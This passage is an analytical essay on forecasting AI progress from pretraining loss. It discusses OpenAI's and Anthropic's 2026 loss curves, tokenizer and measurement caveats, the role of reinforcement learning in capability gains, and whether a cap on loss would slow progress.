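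A forecaster who knew the loss of every earlier model exactly and extended the line from February to November would have expected a fall of about 0.017. On the steeper line, the fall was about 0.117. Because the error was in the rate and not the starting level, better prompts or larger token budgets for the older models would not have improved this forecast.

The break may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the data may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement produced the shape of the graph, but Mowshowitz doubts this. The 2024 change in tokens would also not easily explain a break in 2026.

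A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with a large amount of computing power available. On this view, neither the slow period nor the fast one is a good guide to the future. Averaging the two lines from late 2022 to November 2026 gives a fall of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the recent one. An outsider who knew of OpenAI's difficulties might have expected a rebound, but tests of its models don't reveal such difficulties.

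Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The two companies used different texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

People had also misread the earlier slow period. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as evidence against the belief that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. That belief had some basis in OpenAI's case. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 predicted the text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before. But the belief was a poor guide to overall progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Epoch AI dates a faster trend in its capability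 index to early 2024, just when people were saying that pretraining was stalling.

Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. This 22-point gap is more than twice the median gap in *Frontier Lag*. A forecaster who judged o3 by its loss would have expected almost no improvement over GPT-4o. Pretraining loss avoids most elicitation problems because it doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, but for the same reason, forecasts based on it can badly underestimate the finished model.

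Loss began falling faster in early 2026, but the capability indices show no matching break. METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Techkoll notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note. It is therefore unclear how much the faster fall in loss has improved what people can do with the models. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

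Even the index trend may combine separate events. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, each only once. Both companies could have sped up by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. A forecaster who saw two industry-wide accelerations would be more likely to expect a third than one who saw a single change at each of two companies.

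The distinction matters for safety because OpenAI wants developers not to push loss below a set limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress, and a regulator who tracked only loss would miss the progress that continued.
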